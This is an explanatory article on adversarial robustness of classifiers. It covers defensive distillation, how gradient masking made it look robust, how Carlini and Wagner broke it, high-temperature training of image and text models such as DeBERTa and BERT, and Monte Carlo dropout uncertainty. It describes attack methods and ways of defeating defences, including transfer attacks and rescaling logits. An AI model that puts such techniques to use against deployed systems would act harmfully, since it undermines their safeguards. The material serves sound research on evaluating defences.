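# Stochastic forward passes in place of high-temperature softmax outputs for making classifiers robust to adversarial inputs

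## Adversarial inputs, class scores and what an attacker knows

Defensive distillation trains a neural network classifier so that small malicious changes to an input are less likely to change the predicted class. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained one network, then trained a second on the first one's softened class probabilities, which carry some information about the first network's confidence on each training example. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) instead got this information by running each training example through the first network several times, with random parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much the scores varied. They also gave the second network an extra class for inputs it should leave unlabelled.

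### From pixels to a confidence figure

Most of this work starts on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. A network receives each image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It passes the list through several layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and produces ten raw scores, called logits, one per digit. Logits can take any value, including negative ones. For an image of a 1, the logits might be 9 for the digit 1, 5 for the digit 7, 4 for the digit 4, and 0 for the other seven digits.

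The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For class $i$ with logit $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $e^9$ is about 8,103 and the ten exponentials add up to about 8,313, so the digit 1 gets 97.5%, the 7 gets 1.8% and the 4 gets 0.7%. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and people usually call that probability the network's confidence. (Dividing the logits by a number above 1, the softmax temperature, would flatten the probabilities; an ordinary classifier divides by 1.)

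The softmax formula depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all ten leaves every probability unchanged. The probabilities also sum to 1 for any image. A photograph of a shoe, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, would still get ten digit probabilities, because the softmax has no output for "none of these". A confidence of 97.5% therefore describes how far one logit exceeds the others, and may not match how often the network is right on inputs of that kind.

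### Changing the answer

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier give it the wrong class. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Papernot and colleagues illustrate a targeted attack with a handwritten 1 that a network labels 4 after the change, and they suggest that a machine could be made to read a larger sum on a cheque than the customer wrote.

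In the example above, if the attacker's change raises the logit for 4 from 4 to 10 and lowers the logit for 1 from 9 to 6, the softmax gives the 4 a probability of 97.5%, the same as the correct answer had before. Real networks also give wrong answers with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked an MNIST network by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, which leaves the digits legible to people. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

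Researchers mostly use two norms to measure how slight a change is. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The two can differ greatly, so a perturbation size means little unless the norm is named. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 but an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in both norms.

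Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain why changing each pixel by only 0.1 can fool a classifier. If an attacker moves each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$, up where the pixel's weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a 784-pixel MNIST image and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 78.4 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, because it pushes the sum up about as often as down. They checked this by training two networks on images with random noise added. The networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial images, about as many as without the noise.

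### Weak attacks and strong ones

An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute the gradient of its error with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the error grows as that pixel brightens. Most attacks use this gradient to adjust the pixels, much as training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. It needs little computation but is a weak attack. Papernot and McDaniel use the broader name fast gradient method (FGM).

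The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many small steps of this kind and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same, but usually starts from a random point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at very similar levels of error, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

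The Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA) changes a few pixels a lot. It estimates how each pixel affects each class score, alters the pixels that most favour the chosen wrong class, and repeats. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported 97.10% success with it on MNIST while changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32.

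Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem: find the smallest change that makes the wrong class's logit the highest. Their attack also has a confidence setting, which is the margin by which the wrong class must win. At a margin of zero the search stops just over the border between two classes, where the network's probabilities are nearly tied. At a large margin it continues until the network assigns the wrong class near-certainty. Any defence that looks for hesitation has to cope with an attacker who can turn that dial. (The "AdaDelta" attack in Papernot and McDaniel's experiments belongs to this family.)

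Carlini and Wagner compared the older attacks with their own on undefended networks, using a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. They counted an attack as successful however much it changed the input, so the average size of the change matters as much as the success rate.

| Attack | Size measured as | MNIST: success, average size | CIFAR-10: success, average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 42%, 0.26 | 51%, 0.029 |
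| Iterative gradient sign (BIM) | L∞ | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.014 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.013 |
| JSMA (on logits) | pixels changed | 100%, 56 | 100%, 58 |
| Carlini-Wagner | pixels changed | 100%, 16 | 100%, 13 |

FGSM misses more than half of its targets on MNIST. JSMA reaches its targets, but has to alter more than three times as many pixels as the optimisation attack. Stopping these two attacks is therefore only weak evidence that a defence is robust.

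CIFAR-10, the other dataset in the table, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as truck and airplane. It is harder than MNIST, and results on MNIST don't always carry over to it. For example, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that one published detector picked out adversarial digits by faint marks the attacks had left in the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly black in MNIST images. The detector had seemed to rely on a deeper statistical property of the images. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

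### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and works from the network's outputs on chosen inputs or from general knowledge of the task. Attackers can also have partial knowledge. The 2015 JSMA paper ranks attackers from those who have both the network and its training data to those who can only collect pairs of inputs and outputs. If a defence uses randomness, the threat model must also specify what the attacker knows about the random choices. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the white-box attacker knows the distribution of these choices but not their values on a given run.

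An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. An attacker with white-box access knows every weight of the network but can still run a standard attack that isn't adapted to the defence, as many evaluations have done.

Black-box attacks work as well as they do because an adversarial input that fools one network often fools another that someone else trained on different data. The attacker trains a substitute, attacks it with full access, and sends the results to the real target. The substitute can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler method, could each stand in for every type of model in the study except decision trees. Transferred attacks do require larger changes to the input. When Carlini and Wagner split the training data between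 attacker and defender in 2017, their attack on an unprotected MNIST network still worked 98% of the time, but with an average L2 change of 5.1, compared with about 2 for a direct attack.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also make attacks fail through gradient masking, without making the network any more accurate on altered images. If the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, an attack that follows it won't find the misclassified images, even though they are still close to the original. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term for a category of defences and showed that attacks transferred from a substitute model get round them. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that masking can also be an unintended effect of a design chosen for other reasons.

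The standard symptom of an unhelpful gradient is a network that resists white-box attacks but falls to black-box attacks. A white-box attacker could always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. When they do worse, adversarial examples exist, since the black-box attacker found them, but the white-box search failed because the gradient did not lead to them. The networks of Mądry and colleagues show the expected order. Under their strongest white-box attacks, the MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. Under the weaker black-box attacks, the networks kept over 95% and over 64%, respectively.

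Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms of masked gradients, such as one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and attacks that still fail when the size of the change is unlimited. They identify randomness inside the network as one cause, since a gradient from a single random run is a poor estimate of the true gradient. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

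Papernot and McDaniel use the test in the opposite direction, taking resistance to black-box attack as a compelling sign that a defence does not mask gradients. This is weaker evidence, because the white-box and black-box attacks may both be poor, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the symptoms of gradient masking they list may not cover every case.

### Dropout, and how to score a detector

Dropout is a training technique that removes a random selection of the network's neurons at each training step, often half of those in a layer, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. This is meant to stop the network from memorising its training images. Engineers ordinarily turn dropout off after training, so that every prediction uses the whole network. Leaving it on makes repeated runs on the same image differ. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, dropout as a training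 technique gives no significant protection against adversarial examples.

Some defences only try to flag suspicious inputs, without recovering the right class. Such a detector gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both, so either figure alone is nearly meaningless. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network. It flagged 99% of adversarial images made with FGSM and JSMA. Against their own attack, which was not yet designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train flagged 81% at a false positive rate of 28%. When they adapted the attack to the detector, the detector failed completely.

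The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give adversarial inputs lower scores than ordinary ones. If the score measures uncertainty, this would mean the network is typically more confident on adversarial images than on ordinary ones.

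Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that classifiers can be highly confident in wrong answers, so an ordinary classifier's confidence is an unreliable measure of whether to trust it. Can a classifier be trained to signal when its answer shouldn't be trusted? If so, should it learn from the probabilities another network assigns, or from how much that network's scores change when parts of it are removed?

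## High-temperature softmax outputs as training labels

When a network has finished training, it usually gives its chosen class a probability so close to 1 that the other probabilities hold almost no usable information. Defensive distillation trains its second network on the first one's probabilities, so it first has to spread them out. It does this by dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

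$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A classifier with three classes might produce the logits 10, 4 and 2. At $T = 1$, the ordinary setting, the probabilities are about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0003. At $T = 5$ they are 0.665, 0.200 and 0.134, and at $T = 20$ they are 0.415, 0.307 and 0.278. The order of the classes never changes, and all three probabilities approach one third as $T$ grows.

When $T$ is large compared with the logits, the exponentials are nearly straight lines and the formula simplifies to

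$$p_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{z_i - \bar{z}}{NT}$$

where $N$ is the number of classes and $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. For the example at $T = 20$ this gives 0.411, 0.311 and 0.278, close to the exact values. A high-temperature label is therefore roughly a shrunken copy of the logits. Raising the temperature adds no information, but it makes the differences among the losing classes large enough to influence training. The gap between the second and third classes is 0.002 at $T = 1$ and 0.029 at $T = 20$.

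### What a softened label carries

Papernot and colleagues give the example of a badly written 7 that could pass for a 1. Its ordinary label assigns all the probability to 7, just as the label of a neat 7 does. A first network might instead assign 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, and a second network trained on those probabilities learns that this 7 shares features with 1s. The probabilities are specific to the image, so a 7 with a different flaw might have some probability assigned to 9 instead.

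The softened label doesn't indicate how many similar images the first network was trained on. A photograph of a shoe and a clear digit get the same label if both produce logits of 10, 4 and 2. Distillation labels only images the first network was trained on, but some of these are typical and others are the only one of their kind. A split of 0.6 and 0.4 can come from a common ambiguity, such as hundreds of 7s that look like 1s, or from a single odd image whose logits happened to be close together. Raising the temperature flattens the label in the same way in both cases.

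### The procedure

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had introduced distillation as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one that could run on a device such as a phone. Defensive distillation keeps the two networks the same size, because its aim is resistance to attack. It has four steps:

1. Train the first model on the images and their ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
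2. Run every training image through the first model at the same $T$, and store the resulting probabilities as the image's new label.
3. Train the distilled model, which has the same architecture, on the same images with the new labels, again at $T$.
4. Deploy the distilled model at $T = 1$.

Returning to $T = 1$ changes no predictions, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. The method needs no adversarial examples during training and adds no computation at prediction time.

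In the third step, training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p$ holds the first model's probabilities and $q$ the distilled model's. An ordinary label keeps only the term for the correct class, so training pushes every other output towards zero, including the output for 3 when the image is an 8 that resembles a 3. Papernot and colleagues argued that this forces the network to make overconfident predictions. A softened label gives each output its own target, and they expected the distilled model to fit individual images less tightly and its outputs to vary more smoothly around them.

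They also noted a problem with this argument. The cross-entropy is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, so ideal training would make the distilled model a copy of the first one, with no improvement. They attributed the improvement they measured to real training being approximate and using a finite set of images.

### The 2016 results

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on 100 test images from each dataset. They used JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, to try to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes. That made 900 attempts per network, and each attempt could alter at most 112 input values.

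| Distillation temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy changed little at $T = 20$, falling from 99.51% to 99.05% for the MNIST network and rising from 80.95% to 81.39% for the CIFAR-10 network. Papernot and colleagues also estimated the smallest change that would fool each network. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79%. However, they used the same attack for this estimate, so the true minimum could be far lower if the attack no longer found it reliably.

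Distillation at $T = 1$ had little effect on MNIST, and the attack was slightly more successful on CIFAR-10 than without distillation. The protection evidently depended on the temperature. But a higher temperature both softens the labels and changes how large the logits grow during training, and the table doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

For comparison, Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on labels that gave the correct class 0.9 and every wrong class the same small value. The attack succeeded 86% of the time against this network and about 1% of the time against the distilled network, so they concluded that the relations between classes in the distilled labels protected the network. But a target of 0.9 also discourages large logits, because it penalises a network for becoming too confident. If large logits were what stopped the attack, the comparison network would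 still have been vulnerable.

### Why the attack stopped working

Papernot and colleagues had a mathematical argument for why high temperature should help. The effect of a pixel $x$ on the probability of class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = \frac{p_i}{T} \sum_l p_l \left( \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x} \right)$$

If the logits stay fixed, raising the softmax temperature $T$ makes the network's outputs less sensitive to its inputs. Papernot et al. suggested that training at high temperature encodes this lower sensitivity in the weights, so that it remains when $T$ is set back to 1, though they acknowledged that this needed further analysis. Their measurements seemed to support the idea. Without distillation, the average size of the gradients an attacker would use was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With distillation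 at $T = 100$, it was below that threshold for 7,908 of them. They took this to mean that the network had become smoother.

However, a network trained to match its targets at temperature $T$ can produce the same probabilities at that temperature as an ordinary network by making its logits $T$ times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST. They summed the absolute values of the ten logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

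Suppose training at $T = 20$ has turned the logits 10, 4 and 2 into 200, 80 and 40. The probabilities at that temperature are still 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0003. At $T = 1$, the temperature used after deployment, the second class's probability is about $e^{-120}$, or $10^{-52}$. Every nonzero term in the gradient formula contains the product of two different classes' probabilities, so the gradient shrinks to about that size. Papernot and colleagues ran their experiments with 32-bit numbers, which can't represent positive values much below $10^{-45}$. The computer would store this gradient as zero, so an attack that follows the gradient would have no direction to move in.

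The network assigns every image to the same class at $T = 1$ as at $T = 20$, so it makes the same errors, and the borders between classes are just as close to the original images. The gradient is tiny only because the softmax is saturated, meaning that its output hardly changes when the logits do.

In their 2016 paper, Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over all CIFAR-10 test images, counting wrong answers as zero. The average rose from 71.85% for distillation at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$, which they interpreted as a benefit of distillation. The network's accuracy at $T = 20$ was 81.39%, so its average confidence when it was right must have been about 99.6%.

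Growing logits also make the labels less soft. If the first model's logits grow in full proportion to $T$, its probabilities at $T$ are about as sharp as an ordinary network's, and the new labels are hardly softer than the old ones. This doesn't seem to have happened fully in the 2016 experiments. Papernot and colleagues report that the highest probability from their CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.72 at $T = 1$, 0.14 at $T = 20$ and 0.11 at $T = 40$, which is what logits of ordinary size would give. By $T = 40$ the labels were nearly uniform, since the highest of ten probabilities can't be below 0.1.

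*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method. This result supports the defence less than it might seem, because that method also depends on a gradient that a saturated softmax removes.

### How the defence fell

Papernot and colleagues had written that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner exploited that knowledge with minor changes to JSMA, in the same month as the second report.

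They first worked out why the attack had failed. In its published form, JSMA ranks pixels by their effect on the logits, before the softmax, so a vanishing gradient isn't the problem. The problem is that it treats all changes to the logits as equally important. Moving a losing class from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the output, while moving the winning class from 10 to 0 can change the answer. The attack can therefore reject a useful pixel because of side effects on classes that have no chance of winning. Distillation makes the logits so large that these irrelevant effects dominate. (Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had in fact used the softmax outputs when attacking distilled networks. That version fails because of the vanishing gradients.)

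Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the distilled network's logits by $T$ before applying the softmax and taking the gradient. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against a network distilled at $T = 100$, the modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 on average. They cautioned that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool. The attack worked at every temperature they tried between 1 and 100.

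In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner followed with optimisation attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of images on distilled networks, whether they measured the change by the number of pixels, the L2 norm or the L∞ norm. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from about 95% to 0.5%. The optimisation attacks work on the logits, so they bypass the saturated softmax. If distillation makes all the logits 100 times larger, the gradient of the difference between two logits also becomes 100 times larger but keeps the same direction.

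The second way around the defence doesn't use the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples with a large confidence margin on an undefended network, and the distilled network misclassified them too. The margin matters because two networks that learn the same task have slightly different decision boundaries. An image that only just crosses the first network's boundary may not cross the second's, but one that goes well past the first is likely to cross both. They recommended this as a standard test and argued that anyone proposing a defence should have to show that it stops adversarial examples from transferring between networks.

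Carlini and Wagner also questioned the rationale for distillation. Softer labels might remove adversarial examples if these came from overfitting, which leaves a network with small blind spots between its training images. But Goodfellow and colleagues had traced adversarial examples to the way many small pixel changes add up in a nearly linear function, and softer labels have no obvious effect on that.

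By 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade defensive distillation. They named gradient masking and the transfer of adversarial inputs between models as its two failures, and designed their uncertainty labels to address both.

### High training temperature without distillation

Some recent work drops the first model and the softened labels, and trains one network on ordinary labels at a high temperature before running it at $T = 1$. This isolates the effect of temperature on the logits, which the 2016 experiments did not separate from the effect of the softened labels.

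Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, reported that such training makes image classifiers much more robust to untargeted attacks. They trained ResNet50, a common image network, at temperatures from 0.1 to 100. They then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, both limited to 8/255 of the pixel range in the L∞ norm. Under attack, the network still classified the following shares of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

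| Training temperature | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At $T = 100$, PGD lowers the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The same team also trained a ResNet50 on adversarial images at the ordinary temperature. Its accuracy was only 42.63% under PGD, and training this way lowered its accuracy on clean images by almost nine points. Such a large improvement from changing one number in the softmax, with no loss of clean accuracy, would be remarkable if it held up.

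The table suggests masking. Between temperatures of 10 and 30, accuracy under PGD jumps from under 1% to over 91%, while accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack barely changes. At $T = 100$, Carlini-Wagner fools the network on more than half of the images that PGD fails on, within the same limit on pixel changes. The 37.32% accuracy that remains is probably still too high, because the attack was running far below full strength. On the ordinary network it left accuracy at 19.19%, while PGD reduced it to zero.

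Xuan and colleagues generated all their attacks at $T = 1$, which they say avoids weakening the attacker's gradients. But this weakens the gradients if the network was trained at a high temperature. Running at $T = 1$ saturated the softmax in defensive distillation, and Carlini and Wagner had to divide the logits by $T$ to recover the gradient. Xuan and colleagues list weak gradients among the reasons for the robustness. They also observe that the attack hardly changes the logits of networks trained at high temperature, which would happen if the networks were robust, but also if the attack had no gradient to follow.

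Their main explanation is that high temperature leaves an image's internal representation about equally far from all the wrong classes, so an untargeted attack is pulled toward all of them at once. They concede that the networks have no robustness to targeted attacks, and they set aside two well-known untargeted attacks, DLR and FAB, because these choose their own targets. The lack of robustness to targeted attacks undermines most of the claim, because someone who only wants a wrong answer can run a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn and keep whichever works. Carlini and Wagner describe untargeted attacks as a less computationally demanding and often less accurate substitute for this procedure.

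### Correcting the temperature before attacking

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) had already published a test for this kind of claim in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They worked on text classifiers, where an attack typically replaces words one at a time and uses the class probabilities to find which replacements help. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.99% whatever the attacker tries, the probabilities provide almost no information about which replacements to choose.

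They demonstrated the problem on DeBERTa, a language model that they had trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Its accuracy under an attack called TextFooler was 17.82%. They then divided its logits by a temperature far below 1, which raised its confidence in every answer to nearly 100% without changing any answer. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose to 54.35%.

An attacker can get around this by rescaling the logits before searching. Raina and colleagues picked a temperature that made the network's confidence match its accuracy on ordinary labelled text, ran the attack on this rescaled copy, and then tried the resulting texts on the original network. Accuracy fell back to 17.82%. They also tried a slower version that searches directly for the temperature at which the attack does best. This worked better when the network was underconfident. Both versions require access to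 the logits.

They then applied the test to training temperature. A DeBERTa trained at $T = 200$ kept 56.62% accuracy under an ordinary TextFooler attack and 26.83% after the correction. A comparable network trained at $T = 1$ kept 18.79% after the correction, so most of the apparent robustness was masking, but an advantage of about eight points remained. Adversarial texts made on the $T = 1$ network and transferred to the $T = 200$ network reduced its accuracy to 46.90%. This transferred attack was more effective than the uncorrected direct attack, which is the classic symptom of masking, but much less effective than the corrected attack.

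The remaining eight points may be a real gain. Raina and colleagues suggest that high-temperature training pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so that an attacker has to change the input more. Multiplying all the logits by a constant wouldn't make the attack harder, because it leaves the decision boundaries where they were. Any real gain would have to come from some other change in what the network learns, and they leave that question to future work. The gain also varies a lot between datasets. On a dataset of tweets labelled by emotion, accuracy under TextFooler went from 5.77% to 6.42% at $T = 20$, well within the variation between training runs. On a set of news articles, it fell from 29.46% to 23.50%.

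Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a January 2025 benchmark of defences for text classifiers, tested the method at $T = 10$ and ranked it above older defences such as adversarial training. They also proposed a variant that raises the temperature further for training examples on which the network is undecided. They used two attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, both at their default settings. For BERT, another language model, on the film-review dataset SST2, training at $T = 10$ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 41.63%, and the variant raised it to 43.27%.

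Wang and Lin say the method softens the network's predictions and so counters the illusion that Raina and colleagues described. But a network that trains at $T = 10$ and runs at $T = 1$ tends to have larger logits and more confident predictions, which is how the illusion arises. In another of their experiments, the average number of queries TextFooler needed per text rose from 91 to 163. The network could have become more robust, or its probabilities could have provided too little information to guide the attack.

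The one case both teams tested is BERT trained at $T = 10$ on the film reviews that Raina and colleagues used. Wang and Lin report that accuracy under TextFooler rose from 3.94% to 35.27%, a gain of 31 points. Raina and colleagues, who corrected the temperature before attacking, found a rise from 21.01% to 25.88%, or about five points. The starting accuracies differ so much that the two set-ups can't have been the same, so the comparison is rough. But Wang and Lin's main results include no attack on rescaled logits, and until someone runs one, the smaller gain is the better guide to what high-temperature training achieves.

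## What repeated random passes through a network measure

If a digit classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, those numbers don't show whether it trained on many similar images or hardly any. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is meant to show this by running the image through the network many times, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time. Every run should give something close to 0.6 and 0.4 if the network learned from many similar images, but otherwise one run might strongly favour 7 and the next 1.

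### One image, many passes

The method needs a network that trained with dropout, and has three steps:

1. Leave dropout on after training.
2. Run the same image through the network $N$ times. Each run is a stochastic forward pass, with its own random selection of missing neurons.
3. Record the $N$ sets of logits or probabilities, and compute their average and their spread.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* and demonstrated it on a small image network trained on MNIST, with dropout at a rate of 0.5 just before the last layer. They rotated an image of a 1 in steps to make twelve images, and ran each through the network 100 times. The network predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. On the first image, the logit for 1 was well above the logits for other digits in every pass. On the middle images, the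 ranges of the logits overlapped, and the probability of a 5 could be anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on which neurons were dropped. Gal and Ghahramani suggested that a system should ask a person to label such images.

A network's ordinary prediction can be confident even when the passes disagree. When dropout is applied only before the last layer, the ordinary prediction uses exactly the average of the passes' logits. Suppose half the passes give two classes the logits 10 and 0, and the other half give −4 and 0. The average logits are 3 and 0, which the softmax turns into 95% for the first class. The individual passes give that class either 99.995% or 1.8%, which average to 51%.

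### The passes as samples of plausible networks

Many different settings of a network's weights would fit its training images about equally well. Their predictions mostly agree on images like the training images but may differ on others. A Bayesian treatment keeps all of these settings instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training, and uses the training data to turn it into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for a new image averages the predictions from all possible settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability.

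Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size. Gal and Ghahramani proposed sampling from a simpler distribution instead: take the trained weights and remove random neurons. Each stochastic forward pass then uses one sample. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, give the version for classification:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \omega_n)$$

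Here $\omega$ is a setting of the weights, $D$ is the training data, and $\omega_n$ is the weights that remain after dropout on pass $n$. The right-hand side is the average of the class probabilities over the passes. Running more passes gives a better estimate of the average under dropout, but doesn't bring the dropout distribution closer to the true posterior.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training, combined with the usual penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the mismatch between the distribution produced by randomly dropping neurons and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions and typically becomes less certain far from its data; a deep one stacks several of these. The result covers networks of any depth, provided there is dropout before every layer of weights. It also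 implies that existing networks trained with dropout can provide uncertainty estimates without any changes.

As Li and Gal explain, the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch, penalises the dropout distribution for including weights that the posterior rules out, but not for leaving out weights that the posterior allows. Training therefore tends to settle on one cluster of good weights and ignore others. The outputs of the passes then vary less than they should, and the method can badly underestimate uncertainty.

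### Four measures of the spread

Several statistics reduce the recorded outputs to one number. Let $z_j^{(n)}$ and $p_j^{(n)}$ be the logit and the probability of class $j$ on pass $n$, let a bar mark an average over the $N$ passes, and let $C$ be the number of classes.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logit variance | $\sum_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(z_j^{(n)} - \bar{z}_j\right)^2$ |
| Softmax variance | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(p_j^{(n)} - \bar{p}_j\right)^2$ |
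| Predictive entropy | $H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_j \bar{p}_j \log \bar{p}_j$ |
| Mutual information | $H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n H\left(p^{(n)}\right)$ |

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the class probabilities averaged over the passes. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single passes, which leaves only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between passes. Papernot and McDaniel put a different measure, logit variance, into their labels.

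Three cases with two classes separate these measures. All the figures use natural logarithms.

| What the passes give | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

When half the passes assign nearly all the probability to one class and half to the other, the average is (0.5, 0.5), with a predictive entropy of 0.693. Each pass alone has an entropy of only 0.056, and the difference, 0.637, is the mutual information. If every pass instead gave (0.5, 0.5), the predictive entropy would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero.

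Repeated random passes are meant to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a coin toss, where the best possible forecast is 50% heads and no amount of data will improve it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having learned enough, and more data would reduce it. If an image could be either a 1 or a 7, the passes should agree with each other, each splitting its probability between the two digits. If an image is unlike anything in the training set, the passes should disagree, provided the method works.

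Mutual information is also the amount someone would learn about the network's weights, on average, from being told the image's true label. If all plausible weights give the same probabilities, the label is not evidence for some weights over others, so the mutual information is zero.

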